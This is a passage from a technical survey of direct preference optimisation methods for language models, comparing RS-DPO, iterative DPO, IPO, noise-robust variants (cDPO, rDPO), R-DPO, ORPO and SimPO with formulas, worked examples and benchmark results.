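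In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the pairs but dropped the random acceptance step. A fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs. They kept every pair for which σ(r₁ − r₂) exceeded a threshold, where r₁ and r₂ are the higher and lower rewards. A threshold of 0.85 requires a reward gap of about 1.7. The number of pairs therefore varies by prompt, from none when all the answers have similar rewards to many when the rewards differ widely.

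With this threshold and prompts from Anthropic's dataset, RS-DPO won 74.2% of comparisons on 300 AlpacaEval questions. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave 72.5%, PPO 69.2%, and DPO on the dataset's original pairs 65.3%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so RS-DPO's lead over DPO on the original pairs is convincing, but its lead over best-versus-worst pairing could be due to chance. Khaki and colleagues had to store PPO's policy and reward model at reduced precision to fit them in memory, which may have lowered its score.

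The threshold also needs tuning. Lowering it to 0.80 raised the win rate to 79.7% on Anthropic's prompts but, with the same reward model, cut it from 74.9% to 67.6% on prompts from a question-answering dataset. Khaki and colleagues describe RS-DPO as less resource-intensive than RSO but didn't test the two against each other.

### Iterative and online DPO

RSO can only select from answers that the fine-tuned model already produces. If the model gives an excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 64 has less than a 1% chance of containing it. Iterative DPO addresses this by training in rounds. The policy writes answers, people or a reward model label them, DPO trains on the pairs, and the improved policy writes the answers for the next round. RSO can run in rounds too, though Liu and colleagues tested only one round. Online DPO generates new pairs throughout training, so the answers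 always come from the current policy or a very recent version of it.

Repeated rounds of training lower the effective β if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model. Under the exact solution, each round multiplies its reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), so two rounds multiply the original model's probabilities by exp(2r/β). A single round with half the β would do the same, so two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same target policy as one round at 0.05. Keeping the original reference model throughout avoids this drift.

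How much online data help depends on how they are used. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed training in which the chosen answers are fixed in advance and only the rejected answers come from the current policy. They proved that for small β this is nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers with a weak KL penalty. When β is small, DPO gives every pair a weight close to 0.5. The gradient of the policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own answers, because its probabilities sum to 1. The rejected answers' contributions therefore nearly cancel out, and the remaining gradient mainly raises the probability of the chosen answers.

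Their results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with the proof. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, the online method had a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning. On a smaller dataset, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. The proof doesn't apply when both answers come from the current policy, because the labels then separate good samples from bad ones.

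A little on-policy data can still help. When Pan and colleagues mixed 10% on-policy data into an existing dataset, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% if the dataset's chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% if they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

### Which answer to reject

When a reward model does the labelling, extra answers take little effort to label. A common recipe is to sample five answers and pair the highest-scoring, as the chosen answer, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the expectation that more samples would make better pairs by raising the number from 5 to 200 for four models, versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Performance fluctuated or fell, and it fell most clearly for the instruction-tuned Llama.

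To find out why, they generated 200 answers per prompt and described each answer by its position in the distribution of rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ (σ is not the logistic function here). They picked seven positions: the minimum, μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ, μ + 2σ and the maximum. These form 21 pairs, so training four models on each pair took 84 runs.

Taking the chosen answer at μ + 2σ and the rejected answer at μ − 2σ usually worked best. For the instruction-tuned Llama, this pairing gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points above the conventional method. Taking the rejected answer at μ + σ instead gave only 34.6%, presumably because the two answers were too alike for the model to learn much from them. Pairing the highest-reward answer with the lowest produced the lowest training loss but not the best models, and Xiao and colleagues suspected overfitting.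 The lowest of 200 normally distributed rewards is typically about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, and an answer that bad may be too easy to tell from a good one.

Xiao and colleagues then proposed a shortcut that uses the best of all n answers as the chosen answer and the worst of only five as the rejected one. They call the worst of five an effective proxy for μ − 2σ. But if the rewards are normally distributed, it is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and reaching 2 would take between 25 and 30 samples. The shortcut may work simply because it avoids extreme answers, in which case the exact position of the rejected answer matters less than the headline result suggests.

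With 400 samples, the shortcut gave the instruction-tuned Llama a length-controlled win rate of 49.1%, against 42.0% for maximum–minimum pairs. The SimPO paper had reported 48.2% for ordinary DPO on the same model with five samples, less than a point lower, and 53.7% for SimPO.

Pan and colleagues doubt that the rejected answer matters much. They sorted five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by reward, then varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while holding the other fixed. With the worst answer always rejected, improving the chosen answer from second-worst to best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always chose the best answer and varied the rejected one. In a further test with identical chosen answers, widening the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers added 0.8 points in one case and 1.4 in another.

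They also derived the policy that DPO's loss favours when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

When β is 0.1, DPO multiplies the probability of an answer three times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones by 3^10, or about 59,000, relative to an answer equally common in both. The selection of pairs therefore determines the reward that DPO optimises, and making the rejected answers worse changes little if good answers were already rare among them.

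The two groups' results conflict less than they appear to. Pan and colleagues' "worst" answer was the worst of five, so they never tested the extreme outliers that hurt Xiao and colleagues' models. They also agree that DPO learns little from two nearly identical answers. The rest of the difference may come from which models wrote the answers. Many of Pan and colleagues' chosen answers came from other models, so the policy could gain by imitating them. Xiao and colleagues trained each policy only on its own answers, which gave it less to imitate and made learning depend more on the contrast within each pair.

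### The return of the reward model

Most of these methods bring back the reward model, though removing it was DPO's main attraction. Liu and colleagues defended this by arguing that judging two answers is easier to learn than writing a good one, so a language model learns better from an explicit reward model than from the human pairs alone. Their dialogue results support this, though the new answers may explain some of the improvement.

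RSO brings back RLHF's reward model without its reinforcement learning, and it also needs far fewer computing resources than PPO. The reward model runs once, before training, and needn't share memory with the policy. RSO requires 67 calls to the ranking model per prompt, but each call produces a single token and they can all run in parallel. Liu and colleagues put sampling and ranking at less than 10% of total training time.

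Using a reward model to choose training answers also brings back that model's errors. On held-out human comparisons, RSO's ranking model agreed with people 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue. When Khaki and colleagues switched to a reward model trained on less data, RS-DPO's win rate at a threshold of 0.85 fell from 74.9% to 72.3%, and PPO's fell from 69.8% to 65.2%. RS-DPO seems less sensitive than PPO to a poor reward model, but it is still affected. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a strong reward model, which some tasks lack.

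The pairs also don't record how far apart the reward model scored the two answers. A pair whose scores differ by 0.1 gets the same chosen and rejected labels as a pair whose scores differ by 5, and DPO's loss treats the labels as equally certain in both cases.

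## IPO and overfitting to certain labels (October 2023)

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty loses its effect when DPO treats preference labels as certain. Their paper, which first appeared in October 2023, proposed a new loss, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), to fix this.

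### The argument

1. The logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model only reaches 1 at infinity, so an answer that always wins needs an infinitely higher reward than the loser.
2. The best policy weights answers by exp(r/β), so an infinite reward difference leaves the losing answer with a probability of zero.
3. This happens for every finite β, so raising β can't keep the policy near the reference model on such a pair.
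4. Small samples make uncertain preferences look certain. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time. A single labeller always gives a unanimous result, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one.

RLHF has the same problem in theory, since it shares DPO's objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think it suffers less in practice because regularisation makes reward models underfit, which keeps their rewards finite. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time has this effect. DPO loses that protection when it drops the reward model. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) offers some support for this view. In its experiments, policies trained to match the rewards of an explicit reward model did significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased preference data, but about the same on unbiased data.

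Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the fault to how RLHF and DPO convert preferences into rewards. They wrote a general objective that maximises the average of Ψ(q) minus the KL penalty, where q is the probability that an answer beats a rival and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ), the log-odds. Raising q from 99% to 99.9% then increases Ψ as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, and Ψ becomes infinite as q reaches 100%.

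### The IPO loss

IPO sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. The reward is then the probability that an answer is preferred to a random answer from the distribution that produced the data, so it can't exceed 1.

Suppose there are only two answers, equally common in the data, and the first always beats the second. The first answer is compared with itself half the time, with a 50% chance of winning, so its reward is 0.75. The second answer's reward is 0.25. Under the best policy, their log-ratios differ by the reward difference divided by β, which is 1/(2β). If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the best policy gives the first answer a probability of 62% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 0.1. A very large β leaves the two almost equally likely, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model.

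With h for the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, the loss is

L_IPO = E( ( h − 1/(2β) )² )

The ½ arises because each pair counts twice in the derivation. In one order the first answer wins, and h has a target of 1/β. In the other order the first answer loses, and the target is zero. The two squared errors together are smallest halfway between. (In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi print a version with twice this target, which is equivalent to halving β.)

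When β is 0.1, the target is 5. In state A of the earlier example, the log-ratios are +1 and −1, so h is 2 and the loss is (2 − 5)² = 9. In state B they are −5 and −20, so h is 15 and the loss is (15 − 5)² = 100. Unlike DPO's loss, IPO's is lower in state A than in state B. State B's IPO loss is also higher than that of an untrained policy, which has an h of 0 and a loss of 25.

Like DPO's loss, IPO's depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. State B scores badly because that difference overshoots the target, not because the chosen answer's probability fell. Log-ratios of +10 and −5 would also give a loss of 100, while −50 and −55 would give a perfect score of zero.

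Once h passes the target, the gradient changes sign and training lowers h again. With the hinge loss, the gradient becomes zero instead. Tang, Guo and colleagues later grouped DPO, IPO and SLiC into one family of losses.

### Tests on constructed problems

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with two to four possible answers and no prompts. In one, the dataset contained three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. The policy trained with DPO chose only A at every β they tried, while the one trained with IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They also report that DPO reduces to zero the probability of an answer that never wins. Such answers are common in real data, since half of all answers never win if each appears in just one pair.

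Their last problem had four answers and partly circular preferences. They report that DPO chose an answer that beats one rival 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time, while IPO chose an answer that beats every rival 75% of the time. The preferences printed in the paper don't seem to support the DPO result. When all pairs are equally common, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their total wins. IPO's choice has 2.25 expected wins, against 1.49 for the answer DPO reportedly chose, so DPO's exact solution should choose the same answer as IPO.

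The paper left language models to future work. Six of its seven authors returned to the subject in March 2024 with *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024), which showed that IPO was equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that treats alignment as a game between policies. That month, Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* warned of a discrepancy in the IPO code of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, and directed users to the development version. One of the first published tests of IPO on a language model came from research into mislabelled data.

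### Label noise

DPO tries to widen the margin on every pair without limit, even when the label is wrong. *RE-PO* attributes wrong labels to mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile labellers. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put the noise in preference data at 20% to 40%. The 73% agreement between InstructGPT's labellers suggests somewhat less, since two labellers who were each independently wrong 16% of the time would agree about that often.

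Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are flipped. With L(a, b) for DPO's loss when a is the chosen answer and b the rejected one,

L_cDPO = (1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) + ε · L(y_l, y_w)

This is label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one. The loss is lowest when the policy predicts the recorded label with probability 1 − ε. cDPO therefore has a finite target margin, as IPO does. If ε is 0.1, the target is 2.2. PyTorch's torchtune library includes label smoothing as an option in its DPO loss.

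Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, objected that smoothing biases the loss, and proposed robust DPO (rDPO):

L_rDPO = ( (1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w) ) / (1 − 2ε)

The minus sign is the important change. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) mislabels cDPO's formula as rDPO's, though the two corrections work in opposite directions, as the running example shows.

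| Loss (β = 0.1, ε = 0.1) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.598 | 0.201 |
| IPO | 9 | 100 |
| cDPO | 0.618 | 0.351 |
| rDPO | 0.573 | 0.014 |

Averaged over random label flips, rDPO's loss equals DPO's loss on clean labels. In state A, rDPO's loss is 0.573 for a correct label and 0.823 for a flipped one. When one label in ten is flipped, the average is 0.598, which equals DPO's loss on the clean label.

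In the gradient, cDPO subtracts ε from DPO's weight for each pair, while rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO gives every pair more weight than DPO does. In state B, the weight is 0.182 for DPO, 0.082 for cDPO and 0.307 for rDPO. At this ε, rDPO's weight never falls below 0.125, so it keeps pushing answers apart even when the margin is huge. rDPO corrects for wrong labels but does not address the overfitting that IPO was meant to prevent.

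Chowdhury and colleagues also proved a bound on rDPO's error, for policies of a simple form and data with good coverage. By that bound, rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach a given accuracy as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

### Results with noisy labels

Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the film-review task with GPT-2-large. They kept only pairs with clearly different scores from the sentiment classifier, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the average reward, where 1 is the most positive sentiment.

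| Method | 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Hinge loss (SLiC) | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| cDPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

IPO and cDPO both finished below ordinary DPO, probably because they were too conservative for this task. If 40% of the labels on a set of similar pairs are wrong, DPO settles at a predicted probability of 60%. cDPO also smooths these conflicting labels and settles at 52%. The conflicting labels shrink IPO's target to a fifth of its usual size. Being conservative had no benefit here, because the true preferences were certain and the reward did not penalize divergence from the reference model. The test suited rDPO, which was also given the exact flip rate.

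The same experiment offers little evidence that a separate reward model protects RLHF. PPO with a reward model trained on the noisy labels scored 0.78, below DPO's 0.88. Smoothing the reward model's labels raised PPO's score to 0.87, and rDPO's correction raised it to 0.94.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, with no added noise, the differences were smaller. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, DPO raised the fine-tuned model's win rate by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and rDPO by 51.2%. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε for rDPO and found that 0.1 worked best. They used the same value for cDPO, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage.

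Papers proposing newer methods have found both corrections less effective. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped 10% to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that performance declined more slowly with cDPO and rDPO than with DPO, but still noticeably. Both methods apply one flip rate to every pair, although people are more likely to mislabel a close comparison than an obvious one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a flip probability for each pair. A pair with a 50% flip probability has no influence on training, and above 50% the update reverses direction. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that rDPO's correction is unbiased when flips are random and equally likely in either direction, but an attacker can choose which labels to flip.

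*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured win rates against a DPO model trained on clean labels. DPO's win rate fell by a quarter, from 45.9% at a flip rate of 10% to 34.5% at 30%. This is a milder effect than the one *ROPO* cites, where 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%. The 2026 paper's method, which gives less weight to pairs that look unreliable, won 53.4% at the lower flip rate and 55.1% at the higher one. The small rise may be chance, since extra noise is unlikely to have helped. But because the method beat DPO trained on clean labels, it may also be correcting errors in the original data.

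### Early stopping and a larger β

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can also limit overfitting. Their claim that β makes no difference applies to fully converged training, and ordinary runs stop well before that. In the three-answer problem, they trained for 18,000 steps on batches of nine, so each comparison was used about 54,000 times. Chowdhury and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps, which covered their 10,000 training pairs only 1.6 times. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses the effect of noise after a limited number of steps because ordinary runs stop before convergence.

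In a short run, β still matters, because a model trained to the same loss with a larger β has changed much less on its training pairs. Overfitting didn't prevent DPO from producing good models. In the month the IPO paper appeared, *ZEPHYR* reported that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO had beaten Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

Early stopping would have helped in the film-review test, where DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps and 0.88 after 1,000. But the score dropped to 0.72 in between, and choosing the right checkpoint requires a reliable measure of quality, which is hard to get if the held-out labels are noisy too. Stopping also ends training on every pair at once, when the model may have overfit some pairs and learned little from others.

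IPO avoids this overfitting by giving each pair a target, but the target is the same whether the chosen answer is slightly or far better. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues more broadly that existing DPO-style losses don't interpolate properly between the reference model and the preferences people express.

Comparing DPO and IPO at the same β would be unfair. On a pair where 80% of labels favour one answer, a β of 0.1 leads DPO to separate the log-ratios by 13.9 and IPO by 3. Hugging Face's *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms* instead trained each method at a range of β values, from 0.01 to 0.9, on two models of about 7 billion parameters.

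## R-DPO, ORPO and SimPO on length bias and the reference model (March to May 2024)

Preference data favours long answers because people and model judges both tend to rate them higher. Random labelling errors partly cancel out over a large dataset, but this bias doesn't. Three papers from the spring of 2024 changed how length enters the loss. R-DPO, in March, added a length penalty to DPO. ORPO, also in March, and SimPO, in May, removed the reference model and scored an answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the total.

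### How a small bias grows

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured length bias in two datasets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. For the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Although these differences are small, Pythia 2.8B wrote answers about twice as long on average after DPO training on this data. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

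The log-ratio can amplify a small length bias because it is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in a chosen answer by 0.1. The log-ratio then rises by 20 for a 200-token answer but only by 5 for a 50-token one. With β at 0.1, the long answer adds 2 to the margin and the short one 0.5, so the policy reduces the loss most by learning to imitate long chosen answers. Long rejected answers lose probability faster for the same reason. The two effects would roughly balance if chosen and rejected answers were equally long, but in both datasets the chosen ones are longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO is sensitive to length and reports that its correction shortened answers by 10% to 40%.

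Park and colleagues also looked for length bias in DPO's implicit reward. Length had little or no relation to reward on the answers in the dataset, but it explained between 30% and 46% of the variation in reward on answers the trained policy wrote. They concluded that DPO's implicit reward, like an explicit reward model, becomes unreliable on answers unlike its training data.

However, part of that relation would exist even if training had given the policy no preference for length. The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, and each extra token adds an amount that is never negative on average, so longer answers from the policy would tend to have higher implicit rewards. The doubling in length is therefore better evidence of a problem.

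Model judges are biased towards long answers, so an increase in length can look like an improvement. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation of 0.96 between the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models and the average number of unique tokens in their answers.

### R-DPO's length penalty

R-DPO (regularised DPO) starts by charging for length in the RLHF objective. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer and α for the cost per token, the aim is to maximise

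E( r(x, y) − α|y| ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Repeating DPO's derivation with this cost included gives

L_R-DPO = −E( log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + α|y_w| − α|y_l| ) )

Giving a long chosen answer a bonus reduces how much the policy learns from that pair, because length already accounts for part of the labeller's choice. The sign of the length term can therefore look wrong at first. Suppose α is 0.01, the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50. The length term is 1.5, so the pair starts training with a predicted probability of 82% and a gradient weight of 0.18, instead of the usual 50% and 0.5. If the short answer had been chosen, the starting weight would be 0.82, about four and a half times as large.

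With the penalty, answers stayed close in length to the fine-tuned model's. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. That is a good result for the penalty, since GPT-4 favors long answers when judging.

Park and colleagues also report improvements of nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries at equal length. They compared penalised runs that used a small β with ordinary DPO runs at a β of 0.5, which happened to produce answers of similar length. The penalised policies had also moved further from the reference model. The comparison therefore shows that the penalty allows training to move a policy further from the reference model without making its answers longer, but not that the penalty alone produces a 20% gain.

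Length bias may also explain why DPO's win rate on dialogue peaked early in the original paper. When Park and colleagues repeated that experiment, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data), when its answers were already almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence increased. The penalised run improved steadily over two epochs and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, while its answers were about half as long and its divergence was less than 40% as large. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the judge's bias towards long answers and then failed to learn subtler preferences.

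The R-DPO experiments covered one model size and two fairly small datasets. The method also works only for biases that can be expressed as a number, so it can't correct a preference for confident-sounding answers, for example, without some measure of confidence.

### ORPO: fine-tuning and preferences in one stage

Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO; Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage, with no reference model.

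ORPO addresses a problem with supervised fine-tuning. When a 350-million-parameter model was trained only on the chosen answers from Anthropic's dataset, the log-probabilities of the rejected answers rose too, sometimes above those of the chosen ones. Fine-tuning makes conversational text more likely in general, including both answers in a pair, and nothing in the loss directly lowers the probability of the rejected one.

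ORPO adds a term that does. It first converts an answer's average log-probability into a number between 0 and 1, and then into odds:

P(y|x) = exp( (1/|y|) · log π(y|x) )

odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / ( 1 − P(y|x) )

L_ORPO = E( −log P(y_w|x) − λ · log σ( log( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) ) )

The first term is the fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer, and λ sets the weight of the second. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, and the rejected answer has 50 tokens with an average of −0.8, then P is 0.61 for the chosen answer and 0.45 for the rejected one. The odds are 1.54 and 0.82, and their ratio is 1.89. The fine-tuning term is 0.5 and the preference term is 0.425 before weighting. With λ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total is 0.54, nearly all of it from the fine-tuning term.

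P is the probability of a typical token, whereas the whole chosen answer has a probability of e^(−100). Because of the averaging, ORPO, like SimPO, doesn't favour an answer simply for having more or fewer tokens. The fine-tuning term partly replaces the reference model, because it becomes large if the chosen answer's probability collapses, as in state B of the earlier example.

Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) won 71.8% of comparisons after ORPO and 50.6% after fine-tuning and DPO on the original AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers instead, it won 6.4% and 0.8%, respectively. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO scored 11.3% on AlpacaEval 2, or 12.2% with a cleaned dataset. Zephyr-β, trained from Mistral 7B with DPO, scored 11.0%, which is close to a tie given standard errors of about one point.

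The DPO baselines in the ORPO paper look weak. Hong et al. report that their Llama 2 model trained with DPO produced outputs they couldn't evaluate, and they treat this as evidence for ORPO. But Khaki et al. and Chowdhury et al. both trained Llama 2 7B successfully with DPO, so the problem was probably in Hong et al.'s setup.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) dropped both the reference model and the fine-tuning term in *SimPO*. They objected that DPO trains an implicit reward that compares the policy with the reference model, although generation uses only the policy. In almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by implicit reward, the rejected answer had the higher average log-probability.

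SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) uses the average log-probability as the reward:

L_SimPO = −E( log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ) )

The chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's by a positive target margin, γ. β is now only a scale factor, since there is no KL penalty for it to control. RRHF had already ranked answers by average log-probability in 2023, as the formulas in Liu and colleagues' survey of DPO show.

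The pair from the ORPO example shows why the average matters. The chosen answer's log-probabilities sum to 200 × −0.5 = −100, and the rejected answer's sum to 50 × −0.8 = −40. The model therefore gives the rejected answer a total probability e^60 times higher, because it is shorter. To reverse this without changing the rejected answer, training would have to raise the chosen answer's average above −0.2, which means raising its typical token probability from 61% to about 82%. Meng and colleagues argue that compensating for length in this way inflates the probabilities of long sequences and can make the output degenerate.

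The model already prefers the chosen answer by average log-probability. With β = 2, the rewards are −1.0 and −1.6, a difference of 0.6. Subtracting a γ of 0.5 leaves 0.1, so the loss is −log σ(0.1) = 0.644. Without γ, the loss would be 0.437 and the pair's gradient weight 0.35. With γ, the weight is 0.48, so training still pushes the two answers apart almost as hard as if the model had no preference. Meng and colleagues compare γ to IPO's target, but IPO pulls the margin back when it exceeds the target, while SimPO keeps widening it with decreasing force.

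DPO instead limits the length problem by subtracting the reference model's log-probability, which is also lower for longer answers, so both log-ratios start at zero whatever the lengths. Meng and colleagues measured the length bias that remains after training, using the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability on held-out data. The correlation was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

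SimPO's loss has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data instead, and found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small. They acknowledge that training could in principle reach a low loss while the model's answers get worse. Removing the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, though DPO could match the memory saving by running the reference model separately.

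### SimPO against DPO

Meng and colleagues used four starting models. For the "Base" settings, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. For the "Instruct" settings, they took the developers' instruction-tuned versions, sampled five new answers per prompt and used PairRM, a small ranking model, to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ordinary win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4.

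| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | R-DPO | ORPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 24.5% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 28.5% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval 2 scores have standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so SimPO's leads there are probably real, but its 1.2-point lead on Arena-Hard is well within the error. R-DPO's length penalty made a clear difference only on Mistral-Base. ORPO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in every setting, though it started from the same fine-tuned models as the others.

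SimPO usually produced longer answers than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. They were 26% longer with Mistral-Base, 21% with Mistral-Instruct and 13% with Llama-3-Base, but slightly shorter with Llama-3-Instruct. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, so part of SimPO's lead there may come from longer answers.

The gap between SimPO and DPO narrowed when Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama-3-Instruct pairs with a stronger reward model, and both methods had an uncorrected win rate of 47.5%. SimPO still led by 5.5 points after the length correction, because its answers were 11% shorter. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, SimPO scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 67.8%, but they were nearly level on Arena-Hard, at 59.1% and 58.9%. Training with SimPO also raised the Gemma model from 36th to 25th on Chatbot Arena. Meng and colleagues submitted only their best model there, so the votes don't compare SimPO with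 DPO.

The results depend heavily on settings, as Meng and colleagues stress. They tuned every method, but the search ranges they list allow 48 combinations of learning rate, β and γ for SimPO and 12 of learning rate and β for DPO. This gives SimPO a small advantage, because its best result is chosen from more attempts.

The learning rate mattered most for abilities other than chat. After users reported that the released Llama 3 models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge, Meng and colleagues retrained with lower rates.

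| Llama-3-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| SimPO, learning rate 4e-7 | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| SimPO, learning rate 5e-7 | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| SimPO, learning rate 1e-6 | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

The SimPO setting that produced the best chat score lowered the mathematics score by 21 points. In a separate test on the same mathematics benchmark, SimPO and DPO both lowered the score from 69% to about 55%. Adding a fine-tuning term to SimPO, as in ORPO, raised its score in that test from 56% to 64%, but cut its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Gemma 2 kept its mathematics score at every learning rate the researchers tried, and they couldn't explain the difference.

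### Length-normalised DPO and the robustness study

Averaging over tokens doesn't require dropping the reference model. Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the answer's length:

L_LN-DPO = −E( log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − (β/|y_l|) · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) )

Suppose the reference model's averages in the running example are −0.6 for the chosen answer and −0.7 for the rejected one. The policy has raised the first by 0.1 and lowered the second by 0.1, so with β = 2 length-normalised DPO has a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513. SimPO would give the same loss with a γ of 0.2, which is β times the gap between the reference model's two averages. Length-normalised DPO is therefore SimPO with a different γ for each pair, set by the reference model.

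In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO over wide ranges of settings, using about 86,000 GPU-hours. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one dataset about safety and helpfulness, then tested the resulting models on prompts from another. An OpenAssistant reward model scored the answers.

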